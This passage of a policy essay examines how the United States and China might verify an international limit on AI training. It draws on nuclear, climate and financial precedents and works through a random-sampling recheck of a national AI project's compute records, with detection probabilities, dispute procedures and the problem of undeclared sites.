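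Fischer, an IAEA official, explained in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* that this arrangement put a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of a thicker Euratom one. He thought the thin layer would be enough if the IAEA could verify both Euratom's and the plant operator's measurements, and if all the samples were truly random.

Once the IAEA had the final say, Moscow gave Euratom some credit. Timerbaev recalls Soviet officials reasoning that France, Belgium and the Netherlands would want to keep control of West Germany's nuclear work in their own interest. This is good evidence that a rival may give some weight to a body it would never trust alone. But the Soviet Union was asking for inspections it would not have to accept itself. An American AI regulator would also have no equivalent of Euratom's French inspectors, whose government wanted them to catch any German violation.

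### China's nuclear regulators

China already lets the IAEA inspect some of its nuclear plants. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an online essay about how AI treaties might fail in China, describes this as a useful precedent. The inspectors work alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, both part of ministries led by the Communist Party. The essay argues that true regulatory independence is unrealistic in China, but competence, transparency and oversight are plausible goals.

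China's arrangement with the IAEA shows that Chinese officials can work with international inspectors without giving up party control. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if inspectors might catch the government cheating. China accepted inspection voluntarily, and the IAEA chooses which plants to inspect from a list of civil plants that China offers. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear power, inspectors are not looking for a secret weapons programme there, and Chinese regulators have never had to decide whether to help them find one.

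### Agreements with reports but no inspectors

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires much less of governments. It applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land. Article 8 requires each country to keep its regulator effectively separate from any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Each government reports on its own compliance, without inspection, and the others discuss the reports at confidential meetings no more than three years apart. A government can withhold information for national security reasons.

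The Convention on Nuclear Safety puts some pressure on governments to separate regulation from promotion, but it can take a long time to work. Japan belonged to the Convention while its nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It created a separate regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. A similar rule for AI would already be awkward for the United States, because the Commerce Department includes CAISI, which tests AI models, and also promotes exports of American AI. A government running a national AI project would find the rule even harder to meet.

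China and the United States reached an even looser compromise at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. China had promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020, and the American government wanted some way to check. President Barack Obama said that checking "need not be intrusive", but that a deal without transparency would be "a hollow victory", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Copenhagen, Obama urges action*.

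China had refused international verification for months, and on the last day of the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks its negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, angrily refused it again in front of Obama. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Talks offer insight into future U.S.-China diplomacy* (2009), Premier Wen Jiabao told his interpreter not to translate Xie's remarks and then worked out a compromise with Obama. China would check its own climate measures, except those paid for with foreign money, and report every two years. The reports would be open to "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty.

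Negotiators had not decided what "international consultations and analysis" meant when they put the phrase in the Copenhagen Accord. It replaced an earlier wording that Chinese officials had found too intrusive. The Nation's *Obama's Copenhagen Deal* reports that Serra, a Brazilian negotiator, shrugged when asked to explain it and said that a panel would work it out. A legal analysis, *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance*, concluded that China and India had accepted more reporting but virtually no international verification. Later guidelines let foreign experts analyse the reports and ask questions, but did not let them discuss whether a country's policies were appropriate.

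The compromise saved the summit, and similarly vague wording might help the United States and China begin sharing reports on AI, but it would do little for a limit on AI training. A country that misreports its emissions gains no sudden advantage over its rivals, and outsiders can estimate its emissions from fuel production and trade. Consultations about a US training report would help China much less, because Chinese officials would have few figures of their own to compare it with.

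### Proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country's regulator would enforce agreed standards on its own developers, and the organisation would judge whether the country was doing this properly. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Like other forms of indirect verification, this would keep foreigners away from developers' secrets.

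The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. In 2015 it announced a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight, and Japan, South Korea and China stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights until Thailand improved. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, sends experts from other countries to assess each member's laws and how well they work. The United States and China are both members. In 2016 the experts gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies.

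These audits are good at finding regulators that lack staff, powers or competence. But an AI regulator could pass every audit and still sign one false report when its own government broke the training limit. Auditors would have to recheck individual findings to catch the false report.

Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder than civilian regulation. They hope civilian rules could be a testing ground for it. Their proposal would therefore suit commercial AI among states that want common rules, but would leave out much of a national project. The threat of losing export markets would also have little effect on a laboratory that sells nothing.

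In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a similar structure in a statement from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice. Each country would have an AI safety authority. An international body would bring the authorities together and make sure that every country adopted minimum precautions, such as registering powerful models. The body could later verify how countries applied their rules and make market access depend on compliance.

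The Venice statement goes further than Trager and colleagues in addressing rival states, since it calls for research into ways of verifying safety claims made by developers and potentially by other states. But it doesn't explain how an authority would inspect its own government's secret work, or who would recheck its findings.

The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues focuses on the two rivals and examines how aims for governing AI can become concrete, checkable claims. For example, "no American training run exceeded the limit without the required tests" is specific enough to check, while "American AI is safe" is too vague. The paper describes three approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Rechecking a regulator's work seems to belong to the first, cryptographic evidence to the second and measuring equipment in data centres to the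 third.

Shih and colleagues consider the three approaches complementary, which makes sense for a national project because none is strong enough alone. They think finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification. The institutes could begin with commercial models, where a mistake would be less dangerous.

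### The training limit, step by step

Suppose the United States has a national project and China wants to know whether it kept to the training limit last year. The project divides the year's work in its declared data centres into 200 records, each covering 0.5 per cent of the computing. The two governments could then proceed like this:

1. The project declares its data centres and gives the American regulator all 200 records. They state what the chips were doing, how large each training run was and which tests came before it.
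2. American inspectors examine every record, visit the data centres and question the staff. They have mistakes corrected and sign the records they accept.
3. The project gives the outside team a hash of each signed record, so that nobody can change a record unnoticed.
4. The outside team draws 30 records at random. A secure facility, such as the jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues suggest, repeats the calculations and reports whether the results match.
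5. If a record does not match, the two governments follow an agreed procedure to find out why.

The project has to seal the records before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise American officials could make sure the chosen 30 were accurate and leave the others false.

Now suppose the project secretly carried out a forbidden run that used 5 per cent of the year's computing, and falsified ten records to hide it. The outsiders will miss the run only if all ten are among the 170 records they do not recheck. The chance of this is 170/200 for the first false record, 169/199 for the second, and so on:

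(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) = 0.19

So the outsiders catch at least one false record about 81 per cent of the time. The chance depends heavily on how many records are false:

| False records out of 200 | Chance of catching at least one by rechecking 30 | By rechecking 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 56% | 84% |
| 10 | 81% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | More than 99% |

If Chinese officials were 70 per cent confident of compliance before the check and expected any violation to involve ten false records, 30 matching results would raise their confidence to 92 per cent. This assumes that the secure facility detects any false record it checks and that the officials place no trust in the American regulator.

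The regulator would matter more for small violations. If a violation involved only one false record, 30 matching results would raise Chinese officials' confidence from 70 to just 73 per cent. If a regulator that had examined all 200 records, and would have reported half of such violations, also reported none, their confidence could rise to 85 per cent. They would still have to judge whether the regulator was that reliable, but for large violations they could rely mainly on the sample.

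Passing this test every year would not show that a regulator was independent, since even a government-controlled regulator would have no need to file a false report while the project stayed within the limit. The test might still help an honest regulator resist pressure, because its head could warn the president that the recheck would probably expose a false report.

Rechecking 30 of these records would repeat 15 per cent of the project's computing for the year, which would be extremely expensive. Dividing the same work into 20,000 smaller records would reduce the cost, because 100 rechecks would almost certainly catch the forbidden run while repeating only 0.5 per cent of the year's computing.

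Secrecy exemptions could defeat the whole procedure. If the Pentagon could withhold 20 of the 200 records as too sensitive for outsiders, the project could put all ten false records among those 20. The outsiders might then recheck all the other 180 without finding a violation. The two governments would need a more secure way to recheck sensitive records instead of exempting them.

### Settling a dispute

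Some mismatches would be innocent. If the project complied but faulty equipment spoiled two of its 200 records, the outsiders would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

The governments could therefore agree that one mismatch would trigger 50 more rechecks. If the first mismatch came from the forbidden run, nine false records would remain, and the outsiders would have a 96 per cent chance of finding another. If it came from the faulty equipment, only one bad record would remain, and their chance of finding it would be 29 per cent. A second mismatch would be much more worrying than the first, though not proof of cheating.

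The nuclear rules also deal with a government that tries to delay. Under INFCIRC/153, some disputes can go to three arbitrators, but the IAEA's board can demand urgent action without waiting for them. The board can also report that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, so a state gains less by obstructing the inspectors. Under a similar AI rule, a project that refused to open a sealed record would lose its clean report, even if nobody could prove a violation.

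It is less clear who would enforce such a rule against the United States or China. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, but both countries have a veto there. If the two countries could not settle a dispute themselves, the accuser's main remedy would be to suspend the agreement and resume its own training. Governments can also obstruct inspections in less obvious ways. The nuclear rules let a state object to individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

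### Undeclared sites

The sample cannot detect violations at undeclared sites. If the American government carried out the forbidden run in a secret data centre, all 200 records could be true and all 30 rechecks would match. If Chinese officials thought that half of American violations would happen at such sites, matching results would raise their confidence to only 80 per cent, instead of 92. If they thought the government would always use a secret site, their confidence would stay at 70 per cent.

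In the 1980s, Iraq accepted IAEA inspections while secretly working on nuclear weapons, partly at a research centre that the inspectors visited regularly. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each state can choose whether to sign it.

An American regulator could help find hidden data centres if the law let it search government property and track purchases of chips and electricity. If Chinese intelligence found a suspicious building, China could test the regulator by asking it to inspect the building within a few days, with outsiders present. Chinese officials might hesitate to ask, because the request would reveal what their intelligence agencies could see.

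After the IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration, it asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two sites that American satellite photographs had helped to identify. It suspected that North Korea had stored waste from undeclared plutonium there. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
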